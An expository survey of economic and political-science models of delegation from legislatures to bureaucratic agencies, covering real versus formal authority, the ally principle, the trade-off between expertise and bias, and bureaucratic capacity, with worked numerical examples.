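A superior who keeps the right to decide may still have little control over what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal and an agent look for a good project among several that seem identical at first. Each learns either everything about the projects or nothing. At least one project would be very bad for the principal, so she would rather do nothing than pick at random.

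If the principal has formal authority and learns about the projects, she chooses her own favorite and overrules the agent where they disagree. If she learns nothing and the agent makes a proposal, she approves it. She knows it is the agent's favorite and may not be hers, but on average it is better for her than doing nothing, and she cannot improve on it. Suppose she is informed about 30 percent of decisions and the agent, independently, about 50 percent. The principal's choice then prevails in 30 percent of cases and the agent's in 35 percent, so the agent has more real authority than the principal despite having no formal authority. In the remaining 35 percent of cases, nothing happens.

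Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. Overloaded principals have less time to investigate each decision, and urgent decisions leave less time for review. Superiors also intervene less often when several of them have to agree. All of these conditions plausibly describe Congress, which oversees many agencies and needs both chambers to agree on a new law. An agency may therefore have a great deal of freedom that no statute gave it.

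An agent who only gives advice can effectively make the decision only while the principal remains uninformed. Aghion and Tirole treat delegation as an irrevocable right to make a particular decision, so the principal cannot overrule the agent even when she knows enough to disagree. This right also gives the agent more reason to look for good projects. When their goals differ enough, an agent who can be overruled may tell the principal less, for fear of how she will use the information.

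### When one choice does not reveal what the expert knows

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal approves the agent's proposal because she doesn't know what to replace it with. In the spatial model, she can always work out the policy she would prefer by subtracting the agent's bias. Callander (2008), in *A Theory of Policy Expertise*, argues that the spatial model oversimplifies expertise by treating what the expert knows as a single piece of information, so that one recommendation can turn a layperson into an expert. Callander calls such expertise *invertible*. On a complex issue, the principal may learn little about what nearby policies would do from seeing which policy the expert chose, even if she also knows what outcome it will produce.

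A small calculation shows how this can protect the agency. Measure the outcome so that the legislature wants 0 and the agency wants 2, and suppose the agency has chosen a policy that produces exactly 2. The legislature expects that moving the policy down by *d* would lower the outcome by *d*, but it cannot be sure. Let the variance of the error be *v* for each unit of change, so that larger departures from the agency's choice are riskier. The legislature's expected loss after the change is

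(2 − *d*)² + *vd*

If *v* is 0, the legislature moves the policy by 2 and gets exactly what it wants, as in the simple model. If *v* is 1, its best change is 1.5, which cuts its loss from 4 to 1.75, so it still overrules the agency. Once *v* reaches 4, any change makes the legislature worse off on average, so it leaves the agency's choice alone even though it could legally reverse it. Because the agency expects this, it can safely use everything it knows.

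For a bias of *b*, the same calculation gives a threshold of *v* = 2*b*. The further an agency's preferences are from the legislature's, the more complex an issue must be for the agency to be safe from being overruled. Callander's theory therefore predicts that legislatures can delegate only issues that are complex enough. He says only that this is consistent with anecdotal evidence.

Callander's argument seems weaker for soot limits than for many other technical decisions. If Congress disliked a limit of 9 micrograms, it could pass a law setting the limit at 10 and roughly predict the consequences, because the health studies are public and cover a range of concentrations. The EPA's independence on that question is probably due more to the difficulty of passing a law. The argument fits better where the parts of a policy depend on one another, as in the design rules for a nuclear reactor,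 so that a legislator who changed one rule could not easily tell what else would change.

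## What the ally principle claims and what it assumes

In the basic model, a smaller bias lowers the legislature's expected loss and raises the cap it sets. Political scientists call both results the ally principle, and some also use the term for the claim that legislatures delegate more often to agencies that share their aims. These three claims need separate treatment because one can hold where another fails.

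### Three claims under one name

Anesi and Seidmann separate a claim about appointments from a claim about discretion. The first is that a principal choosing between agents does best with the least biased one. The running example supports this claim with or without a cap.

The claim about discretion is that a principal gives an agent more freedom the closer the agent's preferences are to its own. Modelers usually say that one agent has more discretion than another if it may choose everything the other may choose and more. By that standard, the basic model supports this claim too under the best cap. An agency with a bias of 2 then chooses policies from −8 to 8, while one with a bias of 4 chooses only from −6 to 6. Without a cap, the claim fails because the ranges become −8 to 12 and −6 to 14. Both are 20 wide, and neither contains the other. The legislature still prefers the closer agency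 but does not give it more freedom.

A model that does not place policies on a line also supports the claim about discretion. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) studies a principal who must pick one of two projects when only the agent knows what each is worth to either party. The agent can hide evidence in a project's favor but cannot fabricate it, as when a firm asks a hiring committee for certificates of the candidates' programming skills. The principal does best by always allowing one project and allowing the other only if its proven value reaches a cutoff. When the two parties' payoffs are unrelated, the cutoff is the value of an average project, and it falls as the payoffs become more correlated. Under the paper's formula for normally distributed payoffs, the cutoff is a third of a standard deviation below average at a correlation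 of 0.5 and 1.3 standard deviations below at 0.9, where about nine projects in ten pass.

The claim about occurrence is that principals delegate more often when preferences are close. In any single case, the basic model gives only a threshold. A legislature that can set a cap gains from delegating if the agency's bias is below R. When R varies across issues, the bias also affects how often the legislature delegates. If R is spread evenly between 0 and 20, the legislature would delegate 90 percent of issues to an agency with a bias of 2, and 70 percent to an agency with a bias of 6. Delegating may also have a fixed cost, as Anesi and Seidmann assume at one point. In the running example, a fixed cost of 10 lowers the threshold from 10 to about 6.4.

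This claim depends on why the principal delegates. *Essays on Delegation and Voter Preferences* (Simpkins 2022) compares delegating to benefit from someone's expertise with delegating out of altruism. Decision makers who want expertise are more likely to delegate to experts who agree with them, while altruistic ones are more willing to delegate to people who disagree with them, presumably because those people gain more from getting their way.

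### The argument and its premises

A short argument supports the claim about appointments without requiring evenly spread states. If two agencies, with biases of 2 and 4, face the same set of permitted policies and choose differently in some state, the less biased agency chooses the lower policy. It prefers that policy even though it wants a higher one than the legislature does, so the legislature must prefer it too. With a cap of 6 and a state of 3, for example, the less biased agency picks 5 and the other picks 6. The less biased agency is therefore at least as good for the legislature in every state, even under a rule designed for its rival, and the legislature can then look for a rule better suited to that agency. Anesi and Seidmann use a similar argument in their own model.

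The state-by-state comparison works only if both agencies have the same information. A closer agency that knew less could pick a worse policy by mistake. The argument also assumes this information is fixed, although agencies often have to invest in acquiring it (*When expertise has to be earned*).

The ally principle also assumes that each agency acts as one person with one ideal point. *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* instead models the agency as an institution whose members disagree, and finds that hierarchy alone is enough to undercut the principle. The principle also assumes that the agency can carry out the policy it chooses and will stay within the permitted set (*When the agency cannot or will not do what it is told*).

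The remaining premises concern the legislature. It must keep its promise not to overrule the agency, and its aims must not change in the meantime (*When an agent that disagrees is the better choice*). It must also know how biased each agency is, since otherwise it could not tell which agency's aims are closer to its own or where to set the cap (*When the agent's bias is unknown*).

The claim about discretion requires a weaker premise about information. It compares how much discretion one agency would get at different levels of bias, so the agency's expertise only has to stay the same as its bias changes. The claim about appointments compares different agencies, so it requires them to have equal expertise. There is little reason to expect that of two real agencies, or of two candidates to run one.

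### How much bias expertise is worth

Governments face this problem when they fill senior posts. Anesi and Seidmann cite research suggesting that political appointees are on average less competent than career civil servants, a concern that grew after Hurricane Katrina. Commentators often assume that governments accept lower competence in exchange for loyalty.

Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, represent a less expert agent as one who knows the state with probability *q* and otherwise knows no more than the principal. An agency that does not know the state picks the average state plus its bias. The legislature then loses *b*² because of the bias and another 33.3 because of the guess. Under full delegation,

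expected loss = *b*² + (1 − *q*) × 33.3

The same formula applies to an agency that always has partial information about the state, if *q* is the share of the state's variance that this information removes. In both cases, *q* is the share of the uncertainty that the agency resolves.

An agency with a bias of 2 that resolves 60 percent of the uncertainty leaves the legislature with a loss of 17.3, of which 4 comes from the bias and 13.3 from the remaining uncertainty. An agency with a bias of 4 that resolves all of the uncertainty leaves it with a loss of 16. The legislature should therefore appoint the more expert agency even though it is more biased, contrary to the ally principle's claim about appointments.

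To offset a small increase in bias, *q* has to rise by 2*b*/33.3, or 0.06*b*, per unit of bias, which is 6 percentage points per unit at a bias of 1 and 24 at a bias of 4. Expertise can therefore compensate easily for a mild disagreement but not for a severe one. To match the friendly agency in the example, an agency has to resolve 75 percent of the uncertainty if its bias is 3 and 96 percent if its bias is 4. Above a bias of about 4.16, even complete knowledge is not enough.

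The rate also depends on the range of possible states, R. It equals 6*b*/R², so doubling R makes expertise four times as valuable relative to closeness.

| R | Loss from keeping the decision | Friendly agency (*b* = 2, *q* = 0.6) | Less friendly expert (*b* = 4, *q* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 16 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 17.3 | 16 |
| 20 | 133.3 | 57.3 | 16 |

The expert is the better choice once R exceeds about 9.5. On a well-understood question, where R is 5, the legislature should prefer the friendly agency and would rather decide for itself than give the expert full control.

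Caps increase the expert's advantage. The expert's best cap is 6, which reduces the legislature's loss from 16 to 11.7. If the friendly agency either knows the state or knows nothing, its best cap is 8, which reduces the loss only from 17.3 to 17.0, because most of that loss comes from ignorance, which a cap cannot reduce. The legislature should therefore appoint the expert, contrary to the claim about appointments, but give it less freedom than it would have given the friendlier agency, consistent with the claim about discretion.

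### Risk aversion and fixed uncertainty

Squared losses build in risk aversion, but Bendor and Meirowitz found that surprisingly few of the literature's results depend on it. They found that a surprising number depend instead on a standard assumption that modelers had mostly ignored, which is that uncertainty is fixed relative to policies. Under this assumption, someone who does not know the state is equally unsure about the outcome of every policy.

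The running example no longer assumes risk aversion if the loss is the plain distance. Fully informed agencies with biases of 2 and 4 then give the legislature losses of 2 and 4, so the closer one is still better. Expertise can still make up for bias, but for less of it than under risk aversion. The friendly agency that knows the state 60 percent of the time now gives a loss of 3.28, which is less than the expert's 4, although an expert with a bias of 3 would still do better.

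Relaxing the assumption of fixed uncertainty has a larger effect. Suppose everyone knows that the existing policy misses the legislature's aim by 3, while a nonexpert is as unsure as before about the outcome of any new policy. This assumes, as in Callander's model, that knowing what one policy does does not reveal what the others would do. Instead of guessing, an uninformed legislature can now keep the existing policy and lose 9. Full delegation to an expert is then worthwhile only if the expert's bias is below 3, rather than below 5.77.

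An uninformed agency can also leave the policy alone. The friendly agency would do so, because its own loss would be at most 25, compared with 33.3 from a guess. The legislature's expected loss is then 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9, or 6, with the friendly agency, and still 16 with the expert whose bias is 4. The friendly agency is now much better for the legislature, and handing control to the expert is worse than doing nothing. This may be the more realistic case, because most legislation amends an existing policy whose effects people know at least roughly.

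### When only a few states are possible

Even for a single fully informed agency, the claim about discretion depends on how many states are possible. Anesi and Seidmann keep the squared losses and the constant bias but allow only a finite number of equally likely, evenly spaced states. In one of their examples, a murder trial, the evidence may clear the defendant, prove the defendant guilty, or show that there was a murder but not who committed it. A jury too eager to reach a verdict might compromise in the doubtful case by convicting on a lesser charge. To rule this out, judges instruct juries to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offense.

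Suppose that the state can only be −10, 0 or 10. Converted to the units of the running example, their solution is:

| Bias | Policies the legislature should permit | Legislature's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| up to 5 | −10, 0, 10 | 0 |
| 6 | −9.3, 1.3, 10.7 | 0.9 |
| 9 | −7.3, 5.3, 12.7 | 14.2 |
| 12 | −4, 8 | 34.7 |
| above 15 | 0 | 66.7 |

A bias of up to 5 does no harm. In state −10, an agency with a bias of 4 wants −6, which is closer to −10 than to 0, so it chooses −10, as the legislature wants. An agency with a bias of 6 wants −4 and would choose 0 instead. To prevent this, the legislature raises the lowest option, bringing it closer to what the agency wants, and raises the middle option, moving it further away. It also has to raise the top option, or the agency would choose that one in state 0.

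As the bias grows from 6 to 9, all three options move up. Neither list of options contains the other, and the distance from the lowest option to the highest stays at 20. The variance of the agency's choices rises slightly, from 66.8 to 68.2. A small increase in bias therefore does not necessarily reduce discretion by any of these measures.

Larger increases in bias do reduce the agency's discretion. When the bias passes 10, the legislature drops the highest option. Anesi and Seidmann show that whenever an increase is large enough for the agency to lose an option, the lowest remaining option is higher than before and the highest is lower. The claim about appointments holds in every case, since the legislature never does better with a more biased agency.

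The exception to the claim about discretion matters less as the number of states grows. The legislature can leave wide gaps between the permitted policies only because there is no state in which it would want a policy in those gaps. With more states in the same range, the gaps have to narrow. As the bias grows, the legislature removes options one at a time, after each further increase of 5 when there are three states but of only 0.1 when there are 101. Increases that are too small to remove an option therefore become negligible as states are added. The permitted policies approach the unbroken range of the basic model, from *b* − 10 to 10 − *b*.

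Anesi and Seidmann also tried three unevenly spaced states. The pattern of options changed, but almost any small increase in bias still raised some options and left the others unchanged.

### When an agency that knows less is more useful

If two agents are equally biased, the principal always does at least as well with the one who has the higher *q*. Anesi and Seidmann consider a different kind of ignorance, in which an agent cannot tell certain states apart but recognizes all the others. When there are at least four possible states and the bias is moderate, the principal can do better with such an agent than with a full expert.

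Suppose the states are −10, −3.3, 3.3 and 10 and the bias is 9. The best menu for an expert is −5.5, 3.5 and 7.8, and the legislature loses 23.0. The best menu for an agency that cannot distinguish −10 from −3.3 has only two options, −4.3 and 9, and the legislature then loses 16.6.

If offered those two options, an expert would choose 9 in state −3.3 and overshoot by more than 12. The expert's menu therefore needs a middle option at 3.5, which still overshoots by 6.8 in that state. The less expert agency cannot single out state −3.3. When it knows only that the state is one of the two lowest, which average −6.7, it prefers 2.3, exactly halfway between its options. The model assumes that the agency breaks ties in the legislature's favor, so it chooses −4.3.

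An agency with this blind spot and a bias of 10 gives the legislature a loss of 22.2, which is still smaller than its loss under the expert with a bias of 9. The legislature should therefore appoint the agency with the blind spot, even though it is less informed and more biased. Anesi and Seidmann use this result to argue that finding less expertise among political appointees does not prove that governments are trading competence for loyalty.

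Sometimes the agency also gains from its own ignorance. At a bias of 12, the blind spot reduces the legislature's loss from 43.6 to 39.6 and the agency's from 91.6 to 55.6. Anesi and Seidmann compare this to a defense lawyer who avoids asking a client for too much detail, because ethics rules would require her to tell the court about any perjury he intends.

This result does not weaken as the number of states grows, unlike the exception to the claim about discretion. Anesi and Seidmann prove it for evenly spread states, and a variant of their construction works in the running example. With a bias of 2 and a cap of 8, an expert overshoots by 2 in every state up to 6. If the agency instead cannot tell apart the states between 4 and 6, and the legislature bans the policies between 6 and 8, the agency chooses 6 in those states, although it would prefer 7. The legislature's loss there falls from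 4 to 1.3, which lowers its overall loss from 3.47 to 3.20. Under the same ban, an expert would choose 6 in half of those states and 8 in the other half, so the ban would make the legislature worse off.

The legislature benefits only if it knows exactly which states the agency confuses and writes its rule around them. The agency must also remain unable to tell those states apart. In the example with four states, an agency that secretly learned to recognize state −3.3 would choose 9 there, so it would have a reason to learn.

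## When expertise has to be earned

In the models so far, the agency knew the state, or a fixed share of it, from the start. Real agencies have to learn about it by hiring scientists and by commissioning and reading studies, and a legislature can seldom tell how hard they tried. Discretion therefore has to give the agency a reason to acquire knowledge as well as the freedom to use it.

### Paying for expertise with freedom

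In the running example with a bias of 5, suppose that learning the state adds 20 to the agency's losses. If the agency already knew the state, the best cap would be 5. Under that cap, an informed agency gets its favorite policy in every state up to 0 and has to settle for 5 in higher states, so its average policy loss is 16.7. An uninformed agency also picks 5, which is the average state plus its bias, and its average policy loss is 33.3. Learning would therefore reduce the agency's policy loss by only 16.7, less than the 20 it would add, so the agency stays uninformed. The legislature then gets a policy of 5 in every state and loses 58.3 on average, compared with 33.3 if it decided alone.

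A higher cap makes knowledge more valuable, because the agency can act on more of what it learns. If the cap *c* is at least 5, learning is worth

33.3 − (15 − *c*)³/60

This reaches 20 when the cap is about 5.7. The legislature then loses 16.8, barely more than the 16.7 it would lose if the agency had known the state all along.

The legislature must commit to the wider cap in advance. Once the agency has acquired its expertise, the legislature would gain about 0.1 by lowering the cap to 5. If the agency expects this, it will not learn, and the legislature then does best to decide alone, which leaves it 16.5 worse off than if it could commit to the wider cap.

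The same calculation for other biases, still with a learning cost of 20, gives:

| Bias *b* | Best cap for an informed agency | Value of learning under that cap | Lowest cap that both sides can live with | Legislature's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 32.3 | 8 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 6 | 24.8 | 6 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 16.7 | 5.7 | 16.8 |
| 6 | 4 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 23.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 32.2 |

Costly learning makes an agency whose preferences are close to the legislature's more attractive here. Up to a bias of about 4.6, the ordinary best cap leaves the agency enough freedom to make learning worthwhile. Between 4.6 and about 7.1, the legislature has to allow the agency more freedom than it would like in order to make learning worthwhile. Above 7.1, the legislature does better to decide alone. If the agency were already informed, the legislature could gain from delegating at any bias below 10.

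The claim that closer agencies get more discretion holds up less well. For biases between 4.6 and 7.1, the required cap rises with the bias, and the agency's choices always cover a range 10.7 wide. The promise to keep the higher cap also becomes harder to believe, because with a bias of 7 the legislature could gain about 6 by returning to the lower cap after the agency had learned.

### Who becomes an expert

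The agency in this example would invest in knowledge because it cares about policy, but many public employees may not care about it. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, build a model of the civil service around this difference. *Zealots* care about policy and want outcomes somewhat above the legislature's ideal. *Slackers* care only about their pay and the burden of learning. Only the bureaucrats know which type they are.

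The game has two periods. In each, the legislature sets a window of permitted policies centered on the policy it would choose itself, and the bureaucrat picks a policy from that window. A newcomer decides at the start whether to invest in expertise, which reveals the state in the first period and again in the second if the bureaucrat is still there. Between the periods, the bureaucrat can leave for a better-paid job outside government. A bureaucrat who wants to stay may still lose the post, though more secure tenure makes this less likely. A newcomer of unknown type fills any vacancy. The legislature can see who has become an expert, but it can reward expertise only with discretion, not money.

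Slackers never learn and always leave, because expertise brings them nothing and the outside job pays more. Zealots may stay for less money if staying gives them control over policy. In the units of the running example, a zealot with a bias of 2 and a cap of 8 loses only 1.1 in the second period. Zealots still care about the outcome after they leave, so if this one left and a replacement simply carried out a policy of 0, the zealot's loss would be 37.3. Control is therefore worth about 36 to the zealot, enough to cover a wage sacrifice worth 10 and a learning cost of 20. A slacker would give up nothing for the same control, so Gailmard and Patty treat discretion as a form of payment that only zealots value.

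Their model has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, which they call a "regime of clerkship", following the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, the legislature grants no discretion, nobody learns, and everyone leaves after one period. In the other, "politicized competence", newcomers get moderate discretion because some of them are slackers, and experts get at least as much. Zealots learn and try to stay, and slackers leave. The legislature may prefer clerkship when policy involves little uncertainty or when zealots' preferences are very different from its own.

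Neither equilibrium produces the neutral competence that the architects of the American civil service hoped for. Expert slackers would be ideal for the legislature, since they would carry out its favorite policy without pushing their own. But the legislature cannot induce slackers to learn. If it raised the government wage above the outside wage, they would stay in their jobs and still not learn.

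An expert does not have to disagree with the legislature. Gailmard and Patty note that neutral competence returns if the conflict over policy disappears, because zealots then learn and use their knowledge exactly as the legislature would. Their model requires experts who care about policy, and a zealot who shared the legislature's aims would be best. Zealots whose preferences are further from the legislature's have a stronger reason to learn under a given amount of discretion, since they dislike the alternative more. But the legislature is less willing to grant them discretion, and if the distance is large enough it grants none.

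A zealot's incentive to become an expert also depends on who else might take the job. If most potential replacements are zealots too, an official can leave for higher pay and rely on a successor to acquire the expertise. Secure tenure strengthens the incentive because it gives an expert longer to benefit from the investment. Gailmard and Patty use this to defend job protections that critics say cause inefficiency, but they do not claim that reformers introduced the protections for this reason. In the United States, tenure came from a series of executive orders in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries rather than from the Pendleton Act of 1883, which set up the framework of the civil service.

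The legislature in this model makes no promises about future discretion. Once it knows an agency is expert, it gives the agency more freedom because it wants the agency to use what it knows. This encourages the agency to become expert if the freedom the legislature later wants to give is enough to make learning worthwhile. In the running example with a bias of 5, that freedom is not quite enough, so the legislature has to commit in advance to giving more.

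Gailmard and Patty also assume that expertise is worth much more inside government than outside it. They allow some of its value to carry over, but not enough for slackers to acquire expertise just to earn more elsewhere. That assumption seems doubtful where an industry would pay for its regulators' knowledge.

### Experts who want to change someone's mind

Zealots learn because they will make the decision, but *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik 2009) describes a motive for learning that exists only when someone else decides. The model's adviser and decision-maker want the same policy in every state, so the adviser has no bias in the sense used here. They disagree about which states are likely, and each knows what the other believes. The adviser can work harder to raise the chance of finding evidence, and can hide evidence but not fake it.

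Suppose the decision-maker thinks the state is 0 on average and the adviser thinks it is 4. Both put its variance at 33.3, and a piece of evidence would move each of them halfway toward whatever it indicated. Without evidence, the decision-maker chooses 0, which the adviser considers 4 too low on average. Evidence narrows the gap between their views to 2, so the adviser's expected loss from the disagreement falls from 16 to 4. It also halves the uncertainty, which reduces any adviser's expected loss by 16.7. The total reduction is 28.7 for this adviser but only 16.7 for one who already agrees with the decision-maker. The extra 12 comes from what Che and Kartik call the persuasion motive, which a like-minded adviser lacks and therefore works less.

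Presenting no evidence also hurts the adviser, because the decision-maker will suspect that the adviser found evidence of a low state and hid it, and will choose a policy below 0. If silence leads to a policy of −1, the adviser expects a miss of 5 instead of 4 and gains another 9 from having evidence to show.

An adviser with a different opinion does hide some evidence, so the suspicion is justified. If the chance of finding evidence were fixed, a like-minded adviser would be best. But Che and Kartik prove that when that chance depends on the adviser's effort, the decision-maker always does better with an adviser whose opinion differs at least slightly. For small differences, the loss from hidden evidence is negligible compared with the gain from extra effort.

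This result has limited implications for delegation because it concerns differences of opinion, and a difference in preferences does not have the same effect. An adviser who agrees about the odds but has a bias of 4 expects the policy to be 4 too low with or without evidence, so evidence would not reduce the gap. Such an adviser still wants to avoid suspicion, but a small bias need not help the decision-maker. A bias can strengthen the motive to seek evidence if the adviser also has a different opinion that leans the same way. Adding a bias of 2 to the opinion in the example raises the value of evidence by another 8, ignoring any evidence the adviser would hide.

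Delegation also removes the extra motive to learn that disagreement creates. If the adviser made the decision, they would choose 4 without evidence and expect no systematic miss. Learning would then be worth 16.7 to them, the same as to a like-minded adviser. Che and Kartik conclude that the principal must keep authority to benefit from the disagreement. Their result supports consulting people with different views, but not delegating decisions to them.

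An agency that does make the decision may still have to convince a reviewer. Turner (2019), in *Political Agency, Oversight, and Bias*, studies an agent that can invest in the quality of policy and an overseer that reviews the agent's work on behalf of neither side. The principal is a third party affected by the result. Turner finds that when oversight strengthens the agent's incentive to invest, the principal benefits from an agent biased in the opposite direction from the overseer. An agency that favored strict soot limits, for example, might prepare its case more carefully for judges who preferred lax limits than for judges who agreed with it. The reviewer must be able to act on what it finds, because an agency has little reason to prepare for a review it can ignore.

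### An expert who is less sure

Che and Kartik's adviser can choose how hard to search but not what to search for. In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) let the agent choose what to investigate, and find that disagreement can still help when the principal delegates the decision.

In their simplest example, a president must appoint a minister to choose between two policies. Everyone gets 1 if the minister picks the right policy and 0 otherwise. The minister can learn which policy is right, but doing so lowers his own payoff and no one else's. Suppose it lowers his payoff by 0.3, and the president is 80 percent sure that the first policy is right. A minister who shares this belief expects to succeed 80 percent of the time without learning anything, so learning is worth only 0.2 to him and he doesn't bother. An undecided minister expects to succeed only half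 of the time without learning, so learning is worth 0.5 to him and he does it.

In the full model, the minister can investigate in any way he likes, at a cost proportional to the expected reduction in his uncertainty. The paper measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when both policies seem equally likely to be right. A minister's starting opinion now affects what he looks for as well as how much he learns, and this biases his decisions. The president therefore does best with a minister who leans the same way she does, but less strongly.

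A calculation with the paper's cost function shows how the two effects balance. Suppose a minister investigates until he is 90 percent sure of one policy or the other. By the president's own estimate, a minister who shares her 80 percent confidence at the start picks the right policy 90 percent of the time. A minister who starts undecided does no better, because his extra knowledge only makes up for giving her view too little weight. A minister who starts two-thirds sure of the first policy does best, at about 92 percent.

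Ilinov and colleagues show that the president can get the same result by appointing someone who shares her beliefs but is somewhat less keen on the policy she favors. In their model, it also doesn't matter whether the minister makes the decision or only a recommendation. But the benefit depends on the direction of the disagreement. A minister even more convinced than the president would investigate less than a like-minded one, and so would be a worse choice.

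### Officials who take sides

Many officials decide individual cases, and their pay hardly depends on their accuracy. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argues that such officials should be biased either toward or against their clients, the people whose cases they handle. In the model, as set out in a 2004 draft of the article, the official can work to find out which of two treatments a client should get, and the principal loses equally from either mistake. The official's feelings about the client then determine how hard the official works.

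If clients want only the treatment they need, as patients considering heart surgery usually do, accuracy helps them, so sympathetic officials work harder. But suppose half of all taxpayers have cheated. If an honest taxpayer gains 1 when the inspector correctly leaves them alone, and a cheat loses 3 when the inspector correctly investigates, taxpayers as a group lose from accurate inspection. A sympathetic inspector then has a reason not to look closely, while one who dislikes taxpayers wants to find out who has cheated.

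Complaints can give the principal another reason to prefer officials who are hostile to clients, because clients can then gain from careless officials. Clients report mistakes that hurt them but not mistakes in their favor, so supervisors correct mostly the harmful ones. For example, a driver facing a fine wants to avoid it whether or not it is deserved. If a complaint can overturn a wrongful fine, the driver does better with an inaccurate officer.

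Officials in the model do not care directly about getting decisions right, so one with no feelings about clients would work only to keep the job. An official who did care about getting decisions right could work just as hard without taking sides. As with Gailmard and Patty's zealots, the principal accepts bias because it comes with motivation. But when the principal cannot observe applicants' feelings about clients and those feelings vary enough, the jobs attract both the people it most wants to hire and those it least wants. A tax inspectorate that needs tough inspectors might also attract people who want to go easy on taxpayers. Higher wages can worsen the problem by attracting people who only want the money.

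### Making ignorance uncomfortable

A principal can also encourage learning by banning the choice an ignorant agent would make. Ball and Gao credit this idea to Szalay (2005), who studied agents with no bias, and extend it to biased ones. Their agent starts out ignorant and chooses how much effort to put into an experiment, which reveals either the state or nothing. In their version of the running example, the best rule for any bias up to 5 sets a cap and also bans a range of policies around the one the agent would choose if it learned nothing.

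For example, suppose the bias is 2 and learning now always succeeds but imposes a loss of 35 on the agency. Even with complete freedom, the agency would not learn, because it loses only 33.3 by staying ignorant. Now suppose the legislature sets a cap of 8 and bans every policy between 0 and 4. An ignorant agency would prefer 2 but has to choose 0 or 4, so it loses 37.3. An informed agency loses only 1.3, not counting the 35 from learning, because its favorite policy usually lies outside the gap. Learning is now worth 36, so the agency learns. The legislature loses 3.7, close to the 3.47 it would lose with an agency that had known the state from the start.

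When learning can fail, a slight bias reduces the harm this threat does to the legislature. Suppose the agency succeeds in learning 70 percent of the time, and the legislature sets no cap but bans all policies within 2 of the agency's favorite guess. If the agency is unbiased, the legislature has the same favorite guess. After a failure, the agency has to choose −2 or 2, which hurts the legislature too. The legislature's overall expected loss is 11.4.

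If the bias is 0.5, the gap runs from −1.5 to 2.5. After a failure the agency is indifferent between the two ends, and like Ball and Gao's agent it picks the lower one, which is closer to what the legislature wants. The legislature's loss falls to 11.0. The agency's reason to learn is unchanged, because the gap has moved with its preferences. But with a bias of 2 the legislature's loss rises to 13.0, because the loss from the agency's bias when it succeeds outweighs the saving when it fails.

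Ball and Gao prove that some small bias is better than none if effort responds strongly enough to incentives. Roughly, a 1 percent increase in the value of learning must reduce an unbiased agent's chance of failure by more than 1 percent of its current level. The benefit is modest. In their numerical example, converted to the units used here, the best bias never exceeds about 0.9. When it is near that maximum, the gain over an unbiased agent is about 0.3, whereas the legislature would lose 33.3 by deciding alone. Their result undermines the claim about appointments only for choices among agents who are very close to the principal.

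With larger biases, the best rule may include a single isolated policy that both sides consider too high in every state. The agency chooses it only after learning that the state is very high, when the alternatives are even worse. Permitting it therefore makes knowledge more valuable, and for some learning costs this outweighs the harm the policy does.

### Procedures that reduce both drift and expertise

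Legislatures usually control agencies through procedures rather than lists of permitted policies. Bawn (1995) argues in *Political Control Versus Expertise* that procedures that keep an agency close to its political sponsors often yield little technical information, while those that encourage technical competence tend to leave the agency room to drift from its sponsors' goals. In her model, a legislative coalition chooses how independent the agency will be, and may favor competence, control or a mixture depending on how much technical and political uncertainty it faces.

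The earlier formula for a partly informed agency gives a rough estimate of when this trade is worthwhile. A procedure that lowers the bias from 4 to 3 is worth adopting if the share of the uncertainty that the agency resolves falls by less than 21 percentage points. For a procedure that lowers the bias from 2 to 1, the limit is 9 points. Strict procedures are therefore hardest to justify for agencies that already want nearly what the legislature wants.

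In the formula, a procedure reduces the agency's expertise gradually. But when the agency has to choose whether to learn, a small loss of freedom can remove all of its expertise at once. With a bias of 5 and a learning cost of 20, a procedure that in effect lowered the cap from 5.7 to 5 would stop the agency from learning. If the legislature still let the agency decide, the expected loss would rise from 16.8 to 58.3.

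Some procedures avoid the trade by supplying information. The scientific reviews and public comments that the Clean Air Act requires can give the Administrator information that the agency's staff might have missed. They also take staff time, so whether they increase expertise overall depends on what the staff would otherwise have done with that time.

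## When the agency cannot or will not do what it is told

In the basic model, an agency gets exactly the policy it chooses and never exceeds the limits in its statute. Real agencies work through inspectors, clerks and customs officers, who make mistakes and sometimes have views of their own. Agencies also overstep their statutory limits when they expect to get away with it. A legislature that foresees these problems may need to set different limits or choose different people.

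### Agencies that miss what they aim at

*Capacity* is an agency's ability to carry out the policy it has chosen, as distinct from knowing which policy is best. Huber and McCarty, in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, give the example of a senior official who wants to hold imports of a product to a set amount, while the agents at the docks let in too much or too little. In their model the agency aims at a policy, and the outcome differs from it by a random error. The error is zero on average, small errors are more likely than large ones, and the variance is M²/6, where M is the largest possible error.

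Everyone in this model knows equally well which policy is best, so the agency has no expertise to offer. The legislature wants an outcome of 0 and the agency wants *b*. The law sets an upper and a lower bound, and the agency faces a penalty if caught with an outcome outside them. Politicians see only the outcome, so an agency that tries to comply and misses faces the same penalty as one that never tried, and an agency that ignores the law escapes it if the outcome happens to fall inside the bounds.

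Suppose the agency wants 4, its errors can reach 3, and the expected penalty for a violation is 12, allowing for the chance that nobody notices. This example leaves out two features of the full model, a president who can veto the law and a chance that a court or the president resets the policy. With no effective cap, the agency aims at 4. A cap of 4 lowers its aim to 2.8, and a cap of 2 lowers it to 2. Tightening the cap further raises the aim again. The agency aims at 3 under a cap of 1.5, and it ignores any cap of 1 or less and aims at 4. It would have to give up too much of what it wants to have a fair chance of complying with such a strict law, so it risks the penalty instead.

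The furthest that any cap can pull the agency's aim away from its own ideal is

largest pull = expected penalty / 2M

which is 12/6, or 2, in the example. (The formula holds for penalties up to 2M².) The pull depends on M because an error-prone agency has less control over whether it breaks the law. When an agency aims exactly at the cap, lowering its aim by 0.1 reduces the chance of a violation by 3.3 percentage points if its errors can reach 3, but by only 1.7 points if they can reach 6. The sacrifice in policy is the same in both cases. The less capable agency thus gets half as much for trying to comply, and the legislature can pull its aim by only 1.

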